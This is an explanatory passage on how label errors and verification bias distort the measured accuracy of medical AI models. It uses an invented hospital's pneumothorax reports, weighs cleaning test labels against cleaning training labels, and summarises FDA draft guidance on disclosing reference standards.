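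Doctors order CT scans mostly for patients who already look ill. In the invented hospital, 80 reports describe a pneumothorax and 920 do not. Suppose that all 80 patients in the first group have a CT scan, along with a random tenth of the others, and that CT is always right.

| | Patients | Patients with CT | Pneumothorax on CT | No pneumothorax on CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report says "present" | 80 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
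| Report says "absent" | 920 | 92 | 3 | 89 |

A researcher who studies only the scanned patients will conclude that the reports have a sensitivity of 96 percent (70 out of 73) and a specificity of 90 percent. The true figures are 70 percent and 98.9 percent. This is verification bias, and it makes the reports look much better at finding disease than they are because most patients whose disease was missed were never scanned.

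Counting each scanned patient with a negative report ten times restores the correct sensitivity of 70 percent. This works only because the tenth of patients with negative reports who were scanned were chosen at random. In practice, doctors would scan the patients who were still short of breath, and the researcher would have to know the doctors' reasons and adjust for them. Treating everyone without a scan as healthy does not help, because it leaves the reports' apparent sensitivity at 96 percent and counts the 27 pneumothoraces that a perfect model would find in unscanned patients as false alarms.

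Sometimes the kind of evidence behind a label depends on the diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin photographs in which biopsies confirmed the cancers, while doctors' consensus decided which lesions were harmless. Any cancer that the doctors agreed was harmless stayed in the dataset labeled as harmless. Damar and Yaman avoided this problem by including only patients who had a CT scan, but this limited the group to patients whose doctors had thought they needed one.

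A final diagnosis can also depend on the radiology report it is used to check. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* used discharge diagnoses as its standard for disease. At least two specialists labelled each of 1,000 texts, and another settled any differences. This was a careful way to establish what the doctors wrote, but doctors usually read the radiology report before they make a diagnosis, so a mistake in the report can carry over into the diagnosis.

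Stronger evidence can be unsuitable for a particular question. If a study tests whether a model reads radiographs as well as a radiologist, both will be marked wrong for missing disease that isn't visible on the film. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, notes that opinion and practice determine what counts as a reference standard.

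### Better entries in health records

For numbers in a health record, the best remedy is often to transfer them directly from the device instead of copying them, as the clinics that Mays and Mathias studied eventually did. Direct transfer also captures results that staff leave out of the charts. On the Melbourne wards, the 153 normal ketone results missing from the charts were still available from the meters, so a researcher could use the meter data instead.

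Connecting every device to the record costs money and doesn't prevent every mistake. If a nurse scans the wrong patient's wristband, an accurate reading goes into the wrong file. If a device's clock is ten minutes slow, every reading is recorded as ten minutes too early, which is a more consistent error than a tired nurse would make.

Having two people type in the same data roughly halved the average error rate in the studies that Garza and colleagues collected. This double entry takes at least twice the labour and doesn't catch errors already on the form, so it is more practical for a research database than for a busy ward.

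Range checks take less work. The software warns the user about impossible or very unlikely values. In the American clinics, such checks would have caught the stray characters and the glucose reading of 13, but few of the other mistakes. No sensible limit would catch a 3.6 entered as 6.3. Strict limits can even do harm if the software deletes extreme values instead of asking for a second measurement, because the dataset then loses real emergencies, the most important cases for training a model to predict hypoglycaemia.

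### Training labels or test labels?

Suppose the invented hospital can afford 3,000 expert readings. Besides its 1,000 test radiographs, it has 100,000 for training, with the same 6 percent of labels wrong. If experts recheck 3,000 training images at random and are always right, they will correct about 180 of the roughly 6,000 wrong labels, lowering the error rate from 6.0 to 5.8 percent. Even if every image they checked were mislabelled, the rate would fall only to 3 percent.

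The same number of readings would be enough for three readers to label every test image. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would reduce the number of wrong test labels from 60 to 22, and a perfect model's apparent sensitivity would rise from 71 to 99.7 percent. This is a strong reason to start with the test set, especially since a model can often average out random errors in its training labels.

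According to *AI Deployment* (2024), test data must be very high quality, but training can tolerate some noise. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes a project that divided its effort this way. Software labelled more than 560,000 training images, radiologists looked at about 37,000 images, and panels of three adjudicated only the images for tuning and testing.

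Bernhardt and colleagues also advise cleaning the test labels first, and one of their experiments shows why. They compared two models on 50,000 photographs, 40 percent of them mislabelled in ways that depended on the image. The better model was right 69.9 percent of the time and the worse one 65.8 percent, but when scored against the faulty labels, the worse model got 46.5 percent and the better one 45.9. After the team relabelled a tenth of the photographs, the better model led by less than 0.1 points, and after a fifth it led by 0.6. Both scores were still at least 10 points too low, so the cleaning helped to choose a model long before it gave a fair estimate of accuracy.

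Cleaning the training labels helped too, though less than a better training method. A standard network reached 64.1 percent accuracy when 30 percent of its 5,000 training labels were wrong. Relabelling about a third of the images raised this to between 68.4 and 70.9 percent, depending on which model chose the images. A network first trained on unlabelled photographs reached 78.7 percent with the uncorrected labels.

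A panel that takes the whole budget can still produce poor labels if its readers tend to miss the same findings. When each of the three readers misses most thin rims, the majority labels contain only 66 of the 100 pneumothoraces. Against those labels, the model that misses every thin rim has an accuracy of 99.3 percent, while a perfect model has 96.6 percent. The first model's sensitivity appears to be 90 percent but is actually 60 percent. A smaller test set with CT scans would reveal the problem, and the developer could then spend the rest of the budget on thin rims in the training set.

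### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies can sell them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on what applications should contain recommends that the information supplied with a device describe the "criteria/expertise used for determining clinical reference standard" for both the development data and the data used to measure performance. Readers of that description should be able to tell whether the test labels came from one radiologist, a panel or CT.

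The draft also calls for confidence intervals and for results in important subgroups, including by severity of disease. If the invented hospital's developer reported results for small and large pneumothoraces separately, against CT, readers could see that a model missed every thin rim even if its average was high. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that applicants should explain the reference standard and the annotation process for both training and test data.

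These recommendations on the information supplied with a device call for a description but do not prescribe a number of readers or a particular test. They are also not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the document was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the coming year.

Even a plain description of how the labels were made would improve on much published research. In *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms*, Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of software for detecting lung cancer and found that 37 percent left out some part of how they established the correct answers.
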